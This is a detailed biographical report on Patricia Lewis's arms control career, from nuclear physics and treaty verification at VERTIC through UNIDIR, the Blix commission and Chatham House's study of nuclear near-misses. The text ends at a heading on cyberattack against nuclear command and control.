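# Patricia Lewis's career in arms control, from nuclear physics to Chatham House

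## From nuclear physics to treaty verification at VERTIC, to 1997

Patricia Lewis (born 11 April 1957) is a British and Irish nuclear physicist who has worked on arms control since 1986. She started at the Verification Technology Information Centre (VERTIC), a small organisation in London, and ran it from 1989 to 1997. From 1997 to 2008 she directed the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) in Geneva, and from 2008 to 2012 she was deputy director of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies in Monterey, California. She then led research on international security at Chatham House, the London foreign-affairs institute, until the end of 2024. She is now an independent consultant in Cork. Since 2023 she has co-chaired the Scientific Advisory Group, whose 15 experts advise the members of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) on scientific and technical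 matters.

In *Patricia Lewis* (2024), an interview with Chatham House's magazine, Lewis traces her first memory of nuclear deterrence to the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when she was five. She took a physics degree at the University of Manchester in 1978 and a doctorate in nuclear physics at Birmingham in 1981, according to the United Nations press notice *Secretary-General Appoints Patricia Lewis of United Kingdom to Head UN Institute* (1997). The notice also dates her lecturing at Birmingham from 1978, so she presumably taught while doing her doctoral research.

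Lewis specialised in nuclear structure, the study of how protons and neutrons are arranged inside an atomic nucleus. This includes the shape of the nucleus, the energies it can have and how it drops from one state to another. Physicists in this field typically fire a beam of particles at a target and use the radiation that comes out to work out the structure of the nucleus. They learn how radiation detectors behave and how to infer something hidden from indirect signals, though the work is not bomb design.

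In 1982 Lewis went to Calcutta (now Kolkata) to work with disabled children as a special assistant at the city's Rehabilitation Centres for Children. She then lectured in physics at the University of Auckland from 1983 to 1986, doing some of her research in Australia. According to an online encyclopedia, she did that research at the Australian National University in Canberra, but the other accounts of her career don't name the university.

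Lewis began to move away from physics while she was in Auckland. In the Wilson Center's *Interview with Patricia Lewis* (2022), part of an oral history of nuclear policy, she recalled watching the mid-1980s arms race from afar, including Ronald Reagan's "Star Wars" speech on missile defence, Soviet SS-20 missiles and the arrival of American cruise missiles in Europe. With two colleagues she set up Scientists Against Nuclear Arms New Zealand, linked to a British group of the same name. As she did more of this work, her interest in physics declined. After three years she returned to Britain, planning to become a science journalist because explaining science was the part she loved. People at Imperial College London were then setting up VERTIC, and she applied for a job there and got it.

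She still speaks warmly of physics, and told the New Statesman that there is nothing like teaching quantum physics to young people. She also traces her concern for plain writing to her time as a physics student, when she got a low grade for a badly written paper and objected that grammar hardly mattered for a physicist. The marker replied that the public pays for the work and has to be able to understand it.

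### How verification works

Arms control means agreed limits on weapons or their use. It need not abolish any weapons. For example, two states could agree to keep no more than a thousand missiles each. Disarmament means reducing a class of weapons, usually with the goal of eliminating it. The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) covers both, since it bars the spread of nuclear weapons and commits its parties to negotiate disarmament.

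Under either kind of agreement, a state that gives something up wants to know that the others have done so too. Verification is how parties to a treaty check that the others keep it. It generally starts with declarations, in which each party lists what it holds and where. Inspectors then visit some of those places and compare what they find with the list. Remote sensing covers places that inspectors do not reach. Satellites and aircraft take pictures, and seismometers detect tremors from underground explosions.

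Inspectors can rarely go everywhere, so how much can they learn from a sample? Here is an illustration, with invented numbers. A country declares 100 sites, and 5 of them hide a violation. Inspectors choose 10 sites at random. The chance that they hit at least one of the 5 is

P = 1 − C(N − K, n) / C(N, n)

where N is the number of sites, K the number that hide a violation, n the number of inspections, and C(a, b) the number of ways of choosing b things out of a. The fraction is the chance that the inspectors see nothing but clean sites. It is easiest to work out by following the 5 guilty sites, all of which must fall among the 90 that nobody visits:

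(90 × 89 × 88 × 87 × 86) / (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) ≈ 0.58

So P is about 42%. With 30 inspections the top line starts at 70 instead of 90, the fraction falls to 0.16, and P rises to about 84%. Getting to 95% takes 45 inspections, close to half of all the sites.

Whether a 42% chance of detection is good enough depends on what the inspections are for. It may well be enough to deter a government tempted to cheat, and the risk grows with repeated inspections. If the violation stays where it is and the inspectors draw a fresh sample of ten sites each year, the chance of catching it within three years is about 80%. But a 42% chance of detection is a poor guarantee that nobody is cheating.

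The formula also overstates the inspectors' chances, because it assumes that they recognise a violation when they see it and that the violation is at a declared site. If it is at a site missing from the list, the inspectors can visit all 100 declared sites and find nothing. This is the main reason treaties add other sources of information, such as satellite images, overflights, and the right to demand a visit to an undeclared place. Outside information also makes each inspection more effective. If satellite images narrow the search to 20 sites that include all 5 bad ones, ten random inspections among those 20 will find at least one bad site about 98% of the time.

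No combination of verification methods gives 100% certainty, so someone who dislikes a treaty can always ask for one more safeguard. This mattered a great deal politically in the 1980s. The preface to Allan Krass's 1985 book on verification, written at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), treats total certainty as unobtainable and raises the question of what scale of evasion would matter militarily. It adds that disputes about verification often conceal disputes about whether arms control is desirable at all. Lewis similarly told the Wilson Center that work on verification technologies was "highly political" at the time, and that it no longer really is.

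### VERTIC, 1986–1997

VERTIC grew out of that argument. Governments disagreed over what seismometers and satellites could detect, and it helped to have someone outside government who knew. Its first director was Jeremy Leggett, an earth scientist at Imperial College (his surname is mistranscribed as "Nuggets" in the Wilson Center interview). The organisation still exists, as the Verification Research, Training and Information Centre, and describes itself as an independent charity that supports the development, implementation and verification of international agreements.

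Lewis joined VERTIC in its founding year as information officer and senior political analyst, and became executive director in 1989. The job was close to the science journalism she had been aiming for, and the readers included officials and diplomats. VERTIC published a bulletin, *Trust & Verify*, and from 1991 a yearbook on verification. By 1997 it covered environmental agreements as well as arms control, and had a second office in Tbilisi, Georgia. Lewis remembers working on conventional and nuclear forces, the environment and peacekeeping, and thinks few of her contemporaries understand how these fields connect. She also continued to teach, lecturing in physics at Imperial College in 1991–92. The encyclopedia biography lists a fellowship at the Australian National University in 1992–93 but gives no source for it.

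The largest piece of work when she took over was the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, one of the agreements whose later collapse she has regretted. NATO and the Warsaw Pact negotiated it in Vienna and signed it in November 1990. It capped tanks, artillery, other armoured vehicles, combat aircraft and attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Urals. These limits were much harder to verify than limits on missile silos. Satellites can photograph silos, which are large and fixed, but a tank fits in a shed and can be moved to another overnight, and the two alliances had tens of thousands of tanks spread across a continent. Verification therefore also relied heavily on data exchanges and inspections. Each country had to accept only a limited number of inspections, so verifiers had to judge compliance from a sample.

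The Foreign Office commissioned a report on verifying a conventional forces treaty from VERTIC and the United Kingdom Council for Arms Control, which delivered it on 29 September 1989. According to Hansard (1989), the record of the British Parliament, the MP Paul Flynn asked when it would be published. The minister, William Waldegrave, answered that the report had been commissioned on a classified basis to help British officials form policy and consult allies, but that the Foreign Office would be willing to publish an unclassified version if the authors wanted to write one.

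Waldegrave did not name the authors. The only source for the claim that Lewis personally advised the Foreign Office on the treaty during the negotiations is the encyclopedia biography. The claim is very plausible, given that she was a senior analyst at VERTIC and then its director while the report was being written. Her chapter on implementing verification methods in SIPRI's *Verification of Conventional Arms Control in Europe* (1990) is evidence of her expertise. The volume brought together specialists from East and West to examine the proposals then under discussion in Vienna. One of its two editors, the SIPRI researcher Richard Kokoski, had also come to verification from physics.

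The evidence for her part in a United Nations study of verification is similar. The UN General Assembly requested the study in its 1988 resolution *Verification in all its aspects*, which also endorsed 16 principles of verification. The first is that every arms limitation or disarmament agreement needs adequate and effective verification. The Assembly asked a group of government experts to review the UN's existing verification work, identify possible improvements and additions, and make specific recommendations. It is easy to see why this appealed to most member states, since the United States and the Soviet Union checked on each other with their own satellites, while countries without satellites had to rely on what others told them.

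The group considered how the UN might collect data, bring experts and diplomats together, and send the Secretary-General's staff to establish facts. It also looked at aircraft, satellites and the prospects for an international verification system. Its report went to the UN General Assembly in 1990, and that December the Assembly adopted a resolution on it, *Study on the role of the United Nations in the field* (1990), without a vote.

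According to the encyclopedia biography, Lewis was the British government's expert on this study in 1989–90. In Hansard (1992), the minister Douglas Hogg told Flynn, who was still asking, that a consultant from VERTIC had been appointed to the study and that Britain had made a significant contribution to it. Hogg did not name the consultant either. It was probably Lewis, but this is an inference from VERTIC's small size and her role running it.

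The study soon became dated because the Assembly had ordered it during the Cold War. A different group of experts, which did not include Lewis, revisited the subject in 1994 and 1995. Their report, published by the United Nations (1995), broadened the definition of verification from checking a particular agreement to checking any commitment that a party had made and wanted verified. It covered conflict prevention and peacebuilding, which VERTIC was also working on by then.

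The record does not show Lewis taking part in the working group on Arms Control and Regional Security (ACRS), which Israel and a number of Arab states formed after the Madrid peace conference of 1991. The Wilson Center's *ACRS Oral History Project* identifies the group's meetings as the first at which the two sides discussed regional arms control face to face. The Wilson Center's profile page, *Patricia Lewis*, can give the impression that she took part in the talks because it lists a link to that project. The link is to a Wilson Center event, *The ACRS Oral History Project* (2021), where the researchers Hanna Notte and Chen Kane presented their findings. The profile gives her no role in the talks, and she did not bring them up in the 2022 interview. Her connection to the project may be only that the Monterey centre where she had once been deputy director co-organised it.

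Two more roles from the mid-1990s are sourced only to the encyclopedia biography. It says Lewis chaired the UK Gulf Syndrome Study Group, on the unexplained illnesses reported by veterans of the 1991 Gulf War, and was an outside reviewer of the report of the Canberra Commission, a panel convened by the Australian government to work out how the world might eliminate nuclear weapons. The commission's 1996 report proposed early steps such as taking nuclear forces off alert. It also treated effective verification as a condition of reaching zero nuclear weapons and staying there, so a reviewer from VERTIC would have been an obvious choice.

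By her own account, VERTIC's work on the nuclear test ban had more effect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, prohibits all nuclear explosions and depends on a worldwide network of sensors to tell a bomb from an earthquake. VERTIC wrote a long study of how to verify such a ban, and the Swedish government presented it at the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva body that negotiated the treaty. Lewis told the Wilson Center that the study had "quite a big impact" on how the negotiators approached verification. She gave a good share of the credit to a group of government scientists, including the British seismologist Peter Marshall, who had been working on the technical side all along. No outside assessment of the study's influence was available for this report, so the claim rests on Lewis's own, fairly modest estimate.

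She was less happy about the treaty's Article XIV, which keeps it from taking effect until 44 listed countries have ratified it. The treaty is still not in force. Supporters of the rule argued that it would bring everyone in. Lewis thought that it gave each listed country a veto, and that opponents of a test ban had seen this before its supporters did. VERTIC held a large meeting on the problem. By then verification, which VERTIC had worked on, was in decent shape, and the obstacle was political. "We were too late," Lewis said in 2022, though she was not sure that an earlier meeting would have changed anything. She moved to Geneva in 1997.

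## UNIDIR, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Commission and Monterey, 1997–2012

UNIDIR is a small research institute in Geneva that the UN General Assembly set up in 1980 to study disarmament and international security. In July 1997 the United Nations announced that Secretary-General Kofi Annan had appointed Lewis director of the institute, to succeed Sverre Lodgaard of Norway. She stayed for eleven years, longer than any other director so far.

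UNIDIR is an autonomous institute within the UN. Under its statute, the director and staff may not take instructions from any government. The director may hire staff, make agreements with governments and other institutions, and accept donations. The director also drafts the research programme and budget, which a board of trustees must approve. The board also advises the Secretary-General on disarmament.

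In practice the director also has to find most of the money. In her report to the General Assembly for 2004–05, published by the United Nations (2005), Lewis called the grant from the UN's regular budget the guarantee of UNIDIR's independence. In 2004 that grant was $274,200, about 11% of the institute's income, and she expected the share to fall to 5% in 2005. This was mainly because voluntary contributions had grown from about $750,000 in 2003 to an estimated $3.7 million in 2005, though the grant was also shrinking. Two large projects for the European Commission probably account for much of the growth in contributions.

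Donors could not tell UNIDIR what to conclude, but they presumably had much influence over what it studied. The funding problem continued after Lewis left, and a later director told the United Nations that the 2014 grant would cover only 84% of the cost of the director alone.

### What UNIDIR did under Lewis

In 2004–05 UNIDIR had 29 staff, including seven visiting fellows. Only five were core research staff, and core contracts ran for one year at a time. It also took in 26 young researchers from 20 countries. Two thirds of the staff were women. Lewis championed the recruitment of women, and in October 2000 the head of the UN's Geneva office had made her its adviser on gender equality, responsible for finding women candidates for posts, according to the UN staff circular *Appointment* (2000).

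Some of UNIDIR's research covered issues before its neighbour, the Conference on Disarmament. The Conference works by consensus, so a single member can block new work. After finishing the test ban in 1996, it spent years unable to agree on a programme of work. One stalled proposal was a treaty to end the production of fissile material, the plutonium and highly enriched uranium used in nuclear weapons. UNIDIR held seminars on the subject for diplomats and in 1999 published a study by William Walker and Frans Berkhout of existing stocks.

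Negotiations on weapons in space were also stalled. In March 2005 UNIDIR ran a two-day workshop on preventing an arms race in space, with China, Russia and a Canadian foundation as partners. It was also publishing a book on space law by Detlev Wolter. These meetings gave diplomats a place to discuss the subject but did not get negotiations going, and it's hard to see how a research institute could have done so.

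UNIDIR's work on small arms was much more local. After a civil war, aid agencies often try to collect leftover guns by offering a community a development project in return. UNIDIR studied such programmes in Mali, Cambodia and Albania, and had local people assess them. Counting rifles would not have measured the same thing, since a programme can collect many and leave people feeling no safer. In Sierra Leone, UNIDIR and the UN Development Programme based their work on a survey of 1,200 people about guns and personal security.

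The most influential project was probably "Disarmament as Humanitarian Action". It began in 2000 as a series of seminars with the UN's disarmament department and became a multi-year research project in February 2004. Arms control negotiators usually start from the security of states, considering how many weapons each has and what balance between them is tolerable. The project started from the harm weapons do to people, and examined whether negotiators would make more progress if they organised their work around preventing it. Lewis later applied the same idea to nuclear weapons.

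In 2003 UNIDIR also worked with VERTIC to produce a handbook on verification and compliance, Lewis's old subject, as a companion to UNIDIR's dictionary of arms control terms. UNIDIR published both in combined English and Arabic volumes to make arms control easier to discuss in the Middle East.

Lewis wrote little of this herself. Her 2005 report lists ten books and reports from the previous year and names authors or editors for nine, none of them Lewis. For example, John Borrie and Vanessa Martin Randin edited the volume on disarmament as humanitarian action, and Geofrey Mugumya wrote the three studies of weapons collection. Lewis wrote the annual reports, shaped the programme and hired the people, so she deserves credit for the institute's direction but not for its individual findings.

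### The Weapons of Mass Destruction Commission, 2004–2006

Lewis also sat on international commissions while she ran UNIDIR. The first was the Tokyo Forum, which the Japanese government convened in August 1998, a few months after India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons. Its 1999 report set out an action plan on nuclear disarmament, proliferation and terrorism. Soon afterwards the US Senate rejected the test ban treaty.

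The second was larger, and came out of the Iraq war. Hans Blix, a Swedish lawyer and former foreign minister, had led the UN inspectors who looked for banned weapons in Iraq before the American-led invasion of 2003. In his preface to the Weapons of Mass Destruction Commission's *Weapons of Terror* (2006), Blix recalled that Anna Lindh, the Swedish foreign minister, thought that being sceptical about the war was not enough and that governments also needed a better policy on the weapons themselves. In June 2003 she asked Blix to chair an independent commission, an idea that had come from Jayantha Dhanapala, then the UN's head of disarmament and earlier a director of UNIDIR. Lindh was killed that September, but her successors went ahead and gave Blix a free hand. Sweden paid most of the costs.

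The commission had 14 members, including Blix, and met ten times between January 2004 and March 2006. Members served as individuals, not for their governments, though many had held high office. William Perry had been US defence secretary and Gareth Evans Australia's foreign minister. Alexei Arbatov had helped lead the defence committee of Russia's parliament, and Pan Zhenqiang and Vasantha Raghavan were retired generals from China and India. Dhanapala was also a member. No members came from Israel or Pakistan, and the only French member left in 2005.

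The report's biography of Lewis backs up the encyclopedia biography on three of her earlier roles: the UN verification study, the Foreign Office consultancy and the Canberra Commission review. Lewis probably supplied the details herself, but Alyson Bailes, who sat with her on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Commission, had often worked on arms control during 32 years in the British diplomatic service and would have been well placed to spot a mistake.

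*Weapons of Terror* covers nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and makes 60 recommendations, 30 of them on nuclear weapons. The commission argued that as long as any state has nuclear weapons, others will want them and someone may use them, by design or by accident. About 27,000 existed at the time, some 12,000 of them deployed. The commission concluded that the world should outlaw nuclear weapons, as it had outlawed chemical and biological ones, and concentrated on what governments could do in the meantime.

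The commission made the test ban its first priority. A state that cannot test finds it much harder to develop new kinds of warhead, and the commission expected American ratification to lead other countries to ratify. It also asked signatories to consider bringing the treaty into force provisionally, which would have bypassed the rule requiring 44 ratifications. Lewis had disliked that rule from the start, though no source credits her with the suggestion.

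Next came a ban on producing fissile material for weapons. There are two difficulties here, and the commission took both seriously. One is existing stocks. It put military stocks at 1,725 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 155 tonnes of plutonium. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants, treats 25 kilograms of the uranium or 8 kilograms of plutonium as a significant quantity, roughly enough for one bomb. Dividing the stocks by these amounts gives

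1,725,000 / 25 + 155,000 / 8 ≈ 69,000 + 19,000 = 88,000

bombs' worth of material, including what was already in weapons. A ban on new production would therefore still leave enough for a very large arms race, which is why the commission wanted the nuclear states to discuss limits on stocks as well.

The other difficulty is verification. In 2004 the United States declared that "realistic, effective verification" of such a treaty was not achievable. The commission answered that there were few plants to inspect and that the IAEA already inspected plants of this kind in countries like Brazil and Japan. It proposed setting up a group of scientific experts to work on the technical problems, as the Conference on Disarmament had done before the test ban talks.

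Several recommendations were about the weapons that already existed:

- **No first use.** Every nuclear state should promise never to use nuclear weapons first, even in reply to a chemical or biological attack. The commission thought that plans for first use made nuclear war more likely and gave other states a reason to want the weapons.
- **Lower alert.** Russian and American land-based missiles need only 25 to 30 minutes to reach their targets. A government that plans to launch before they land has a few minutes to decide, and it may be reacting to a false alarm. The two countries should drop such plans and store many warheads apart from their missiles.
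- **Deeper cuts.** A 2002 treaty allowed Russia and the United States 1,700 to 2,200 deployed strategic warheads each. The commission wanted at least to halve that. It also wanted them to dismantle the withdrawn warheads under inspection, because the 2002 treaty let them put the warheads in storage.
- **No weapons abroad.** Short-range weapons are smaller and easier to steal. Russia and the United States should move theirs to central stores at home, which for the United States meant taking its bombs out of Europe.

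The last nuclear recommendation was that every nuclear state start planning for its security without nuclear weapons. It is less concrete than the others, but they all lead up to it.

Blix wrote that the members had contributed text and that the report was a joint effort. No source attributes any passage to Lewis. Her one recorded solo part was presenting the report to the head of the UN's Geneva office on 1 June 2006, according to UN Geneva (2006).

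### What governments did with it

The commission's report, *Weapons of Terror*, had very little effect, at least at first. Annan's spokesman praised it and urged countries to study it (UN News, *Annan welcomes report urging broad steps to prevent terrorists from getting WMDs*, 2006). In an article also titled *Weapons of Terror*, Blix (2007) described the reception as overwhelmingly positive but added that the commission had not expected immediate results.

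John Burroughs, an American lawyer who campaigns against nuclear weapons, gave a blunter assessment in *The WMD Commission One Year On* (2007). He found that governments had not started on any of the report's proposals, either the familiar ones or new ones such as a world summit on disarmament and majority votes on procedure at the Conference on Disarmament. Blix testified to a congressional committee but did not get a meeting with anyone in the Bush administration. Burroughs wanted the report to succeed, so his criticism is hard to attribute to hostility.

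The closest thing to a later success was the New START treaty of 2010, which limited Russia and the United States to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, with inspections. The treaty did less than the commission had asked for, and the report probably had little to do with it. Perry may have had more influence through a January 2007 newspaper article in which he, Henry Kissinger, George Shultz and Sam Nunn called for many of the same steps. Blix took the article as a sign that opinion in Washington was changing.

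The main objection was that the programme asked states to give up protection they believed nuclear deterrence gave them. Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening an unbearable response. As Burroughs reported, Baker Spring of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, told Congress that the United States should reject no first use, the test ban and lower alert levels. Spring defended "constructive ambiguity". An enemy planning a chemical attack may hold back if it can't be sure that the reply won't be nuclear, and a promise of no first use removes that doubt. This is a serious argument, and a government that accepts it will refuse several of the commission's recommendations.

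The Weapons of Mass Destruction Commission accepted that deterrence might have kept the peace between the United States and the Soviet Union, but argued that the world of two hostile blocs no longer existed and that deterrence would not stop terrorists or a reckless government. It cited a 2001 joint declaration in which Presidents Bush and Putin said that neither the United States nor Russia regarded the other as an enemy.

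Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, few European governments would now accept the report's claim that the threat deterrence was meant to meet has disappeared. The case for keeping nuclear weapons on lower alert has held up better, because it rests on the risk of mistakes, which are probably more dangerous between enemies.

Burroughs also noticed a gap that is surprising in a report with Lewis's name on it. The report discusses at length how to check that states without nuclear weapons are not building them, but not how to check that nuclear states have got rid of theirs. The hard part is finding hidden warheads and stocks of material. Undeclared sites pose the same problem when inspectors count tanks, but missing one warhead matters far more than missing one tank.

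### Monterey, 2008–2012

Lewis left Geneva in 2008 to become deputy director and scientist-in-residence at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies in Monterey, which researches the spread of weapons and trains specialists in preventing it. In 2009, the American Physical Society gave her its Joseph A. Burton Forum Award, which recognises work on issues where physics and society meet, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Dr. Patricia Lewis*.

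She also served on the society's study *Technical Steps to Support Nuclear Arsenal Downsizing* (2010), which came closer to the question the Blix commission had skipped. It found that cuts in the American arsenal would need technical work in three areas: verifying the reductions, keeping enough skilled people to look after the remaining weapons, and making sure civilian nuclear plants and materials stayed civilian. It advised on how to reduce the arsenal safely, and someone who believed in deterrence could accept most of that advice.

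In 2010–11 Lewis sat on a panel, led by the Swedish diplomat Rolf Ekéus, that advised the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons on its future priorities. The organisation had spent most of its effort overseeing the destruction of chemical weapons stockpiles, and needed to decide what to do as that work wound down.

### The humanitarian argument and the dispute over deterrence

From 2008 to 2010 Lewis also advised the International Commission on Nuclear Non-proliferation and Disarmament, which Evans chaired with Yoriko Kawaguchi, a former Japanese foreign minister. Her 2009 paper for the commission, *A New Approach to Nuclear Disarmament*, applied the idea behind the UNIDIR project to nuclear weapons.

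The paper drew lessons from international humanitarian law, which limits how wars may be fought. It forbids attacks that do not distinguish between soldiers and civilians, and weapons that cause needless suffering. Campaigners and sympathetic governments had used arguments based on it to win treaties against landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. They talked about injuries instead of military balance, brought in doctors and survivors, and did not wait for the largest military powers to agree. Nuclear weapons can kill far more civilians than any landmine could, so the humanitarian case against them is at least as strong.

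The obvious weakness of the humanitarian argument is that landmines never mattered much to any great power's survival, yet the United States, Russia and China still stayed out of the treaty banning them. Nuclear states think that their weapons prevent a catastrophic war. If they are right, the weapons may save more people than they threaten, and the humanitarian argument could favour keeping them. Anyone who wanted to make a convincing humanitarian case for disarmament had to challenge the case for deterrence.

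Lewis and four colleagues tried to do this in *Delegitimizing Nuclear Weapons* (2010), a study for the Swiss foreign ministry. *Delegitimizing Nuclear Weapons* (2011), the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' record of a panel discussion on the subject, lists the other authors as Ken Berry, Benoît Pelopidas, Nikolai Sokov and Ward Wilson. Delegitimizing the weapons meant stripping them of their prestige and discrediting the claim that they are a normal means of defence. Since that claim depends on deterrence, the study examined how good the evidence for deterrence was.

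Key parts of the argument came from Wilson's earlier work. Deterrence relies on the threat to destroy cities, but destroying cities has a poor record of making governments give in, and can stiffen their resistance. The standard counterexample is Japan, which surrendered days after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Wilson replied that conventional bombing had already burned dozens of Japanese cities without making Japan surrender, and that the Soviet Union's entry into the war better explained the timing. Nuclear weapons also did not stop Egypt and Syria from attacking Israel in 1973, or Argentina from seizing the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982.

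Defenders of deterrence had good replies to some of this. *Nuclear Myth-Busting*, a response to Wilson, grants that the bombs may not have decided Japan's surrender, but calls this beside the point because the United States was trying to coerce Japan into acting, whereas deterrence is the attempt to stop someone from acting in the first place. Deterrence began only afterwards, when everyone had seen pictures of the two cities. Defenders usually say of the 1973 and 1982 attacks that nuclear threats protect a state's survival, and that neither attack threatened that.

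The distinction between coercion and deterrence is sound, but it doesn't fully answer Wilson's point. If losing cities moved Japan's leaders so little, it's fair to ask why the threat of losing them should reliably deter anyone. However, a state that attacked the Soviet Union or the United States in 1980 would have faced thousands of bombs, much larger than the few Japan faced in 1945.

Ford (2012) took a different view in *Conceptual Challenges of Nuclear Deterrence*, remarks for a Vienna event at which Wilson also spoke. Ford, whose text the Hudson Institute also published, suggested that deterrence may have worked so well in the Cold War that people now find it easy to doubt. That could be true, but it's nearly impossible to test because there was only one Cold War and nobody can rerun it without nuclear weapons.

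The peaceful record since 1945 proves little about how safe deterrence is. Suppose, purely for illustration, that deterrence has a 1% chance of failing each year. The chance of no failure from 1945 to 2010 would then be 0.99⁶⁵, or about 52%, so the record would be unsurprising. Yet the chance of at least one failure over the following century would be about 63%. The record is evidence against a much higher risk, since at 10% a year the chance of 65 years without a failure is only about 0.1%. But it is not enough to distinguish a 1% risk from a negligible one, which is the difference that matters for policy.

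So the study's claim that deterrence is unproven was easier to defend than a claim that deterrence does not work. Whether that is enough to justify disarmament depends on who bears the burden of proof. Governments with nuclear weapons think it falls on those who favour giving them up, and have not changed their position. Many governments without them came to think it falls on those who want to keep them, and the humanitarian argument led to the TPNW in 2017.

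## Chatham House, 2012–2024: near use, cyberattack and AI in nuclear weapons systems

Lewis returned to Britain in 2012 as research director for international security at Chatham House. Her department worked on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity and satellites, about as wide a range of subjects as at UNIDIR. In September 2022 she told the Wilson Center that she had done her career in reverse, running two organisations when she was young and had the energy for many things at once, then taking less senior jobs that let her go into more depth. At the time, however, she was also Chatham House's acting deputy director. From 2023 she also co-chaired the Scientific Advisory Group. When the institute's magazine interviewed her in December 2024, she was the outgoing director of its International Security Programme.

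Some of Lewis's early work at Chatham House had little to do with weapons. In January 2014 Chatham House and the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, launched the Global Commission on Internet Governance, chaired by Carl Bildt, then Sweden's foreign minister. They feared that the internet was splitting along national lines, and the commission eventually called for a "social compact" to keep it single, open and secure. Sources differ on Lewis's role. CIGI's launch announcement (2014) lists her as a member and a later Chatham House biography calls her a commissioner, but the commission's final report, *One Internet* (2016), names her as one of two co-directors. She probably held both roles, since the report lists the co-directors with both the commissioners and the staff.

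*Space, the Final Frontier for Cybersecurity?* (Livingstone and Lewis, 2016) examines the cybersecurity of satellites, which shipping, banking, weather forecasting and armed forces all rely on. An attacker can block a satellite signal (jamming) or send a false one that passes for the real one (spoofing). Some ship operators were already spoofing signals to hide illegal activity. Livingstone and Lewis wanted a small group of willing states, companies and insurers to develop lightly regulated industry standards, because they thought an international body would be too slow. This was an unusual position for Lewis, who had spent thirty years working on treaties. They also expected many companies to find the fixes too expensive to adopt without a compelling reason, such as legislation or a major incident, which is a fairly good argument for stricter regulation.

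### *Too Close for Comfort*

In *Too Close for Comfort* (2014), Lewis, Heather Williams, Benoît Pelopidas and Sasan Aghlani collected 13 incidents between 1962 and 2002 in which they thought states had come close to using nuclear weapons. Williams and Aghlani worked with Lewis at Chatham House, and Pelopidas had co-written her earlier study of deterrence. The Swiss and Austrian governments supported the project. According to the University of Bristol's *Report reveals 13 ‘disturbing’ nuclear near-misses*, the report was presented to an NPT preparatory committee in New York.

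The authors looked for cases in which someone considered using nuclear weapons and nearly did so because of misjudgment or misperception. They left out accidents with the weapons themselves, which the journalist Eric Schlosser had recently covered. They also left out the Berlin crisis of 1961, because they thought strategic hedging by both sides, not misperception, had driven the escalation. They discussed careless handling separately, including a 2007 incident in which an American bomber crew flew six nuclear-armed cruise missiles between air bases, apparently without knowing they were on board.

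Four of the 13 incidents date from October and November 1962, during or just after the Cuban Missile Crisis. Others include two false alarms at the American warning centre, NORAD, in 1979 and 1980, a Norwegian research rocket that Russian radar operators mistook for a Trident missile in 1995, and two crises between India and Pakistan. The incidents vary in how close they came to nuclear use. In October 1973, according to an aide to one of Israel's leaders, the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, asked the prime minister, Golda Meir, to authorise preparations for a nuclear demonstration, and she refused. That was much further from nuclear use than a warning centre reporting incoming missiles. The total also depends on how one counts. *12 Times We Came Close to Using Nuclear Weapons* (Lewis and Aghlani, 2016), a shorter version for the public, has one fewer.

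One of the closest calls came on the night of 25 September 1983. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was covering a supervisor's shift at Serpukhov-15, the control centre for the satellites that watched for American missile launches. Shortly after midnight an alarm sounded, and the system reported that the United States had launched five Minuteman missiles at the Soviet Union. Petrov checked it, and the reports kept coming. Procedure required him to pass the warning up immediately, because the leadership would have only eight to ten minutes to retaliate.

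Petrov was suspicious because Soviet strategists expected an American first strike to involve far more than five missiles, and because the system could not make out the missiles' trails. He reported a false alarm without being certain, and learned 15 to 20 minutes later that he was right. He later said the system may have mistaken sunlight for a launch, since American territory can reflect it like a mirror when a satellite is in a certain position and under certain atmospheric conditions.

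Lewis and colleagues credited Petrov's scientific background and willingness to depart from procedure. They did not claim that he alone prevented a nuclear war, since a more senior officer might also have judged the alarm false. There is some evidence that Soviet false alarms were frequent. Frequent alarms create more chances for a mistake but also give officers practice in disbelieving them.

The authors concluded that "prudent judgment" had prevented nuclear use on several occasions. By this they meant recognising what one does not know at the time and disobeying orders if necessary, which they distinguished from both training and gut feeling. They also concluded that inadvertent nuclear use was more likely than most people had thought. They wanted governments to give leaders more time to decide, promise not to use nuclear weapons first, avoid large military exercises in tense periods,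 and bring more people into nuclear decisions, perhaps through a "nuclear jury" that included elected representatives.

The evidence supports some of these claims better than others. All 13 incidents ended without a nuclear explosion, as any list of near misses must, so they can't show how often human judgment fails. The absence of nuclear use since 1945 has the same limitation. If each incident independently had a 1% chance of ending in nuclear use, the probability that all 13 would end harmlessly would be about 88%, and even at 10% it would be about 25%.

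Nobody outside government knows how many incidents there were, either. Lewis and colleagues warned that there might be many more than they had found. Aghlani, in an article for Scientists for Global Responsibility also titled *Too Close for Comfort*, thought that secrecy probably hid others. Britain and the United States release more information than most nuclear states, and Lewis and colleagues found no reported case in China. However, more hidden incidents would not necessarily make the picture worse, because they would mean more opportunities for disaster but also more occasions when disaster did not follow.

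Some details of even the documented cases are uncertain. During one of the NORAD alarms, President Carter's adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski was told by telephone that 220 Soviet missiles were on their way, and then that there were 2,200. He was about a minute from calling Carter when a third call told him that no other warning system had detected them. Lewis and colleagues date this incident to June 1980 in one chapter but seem to place it in 1979 in another.

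The two NORAD alarms support having independent sensors at least as much as they support trusting people's intuition. In 1979 staff exposed the error by checking a separate radar system, and in 1980 the other warning systems showed nothing. The advice to buy time holds up either way, because officers need time both to question an alarm and to check it against a second sensor.

Lewis still drew on this research in 2022. She told the Wilson Center that with nuclear weapons "there's no small mistake", and that the probability of their use is usually low but rises dramatically in a crisis, when governments misread each other.

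### Cyberattack on nuclear command and control

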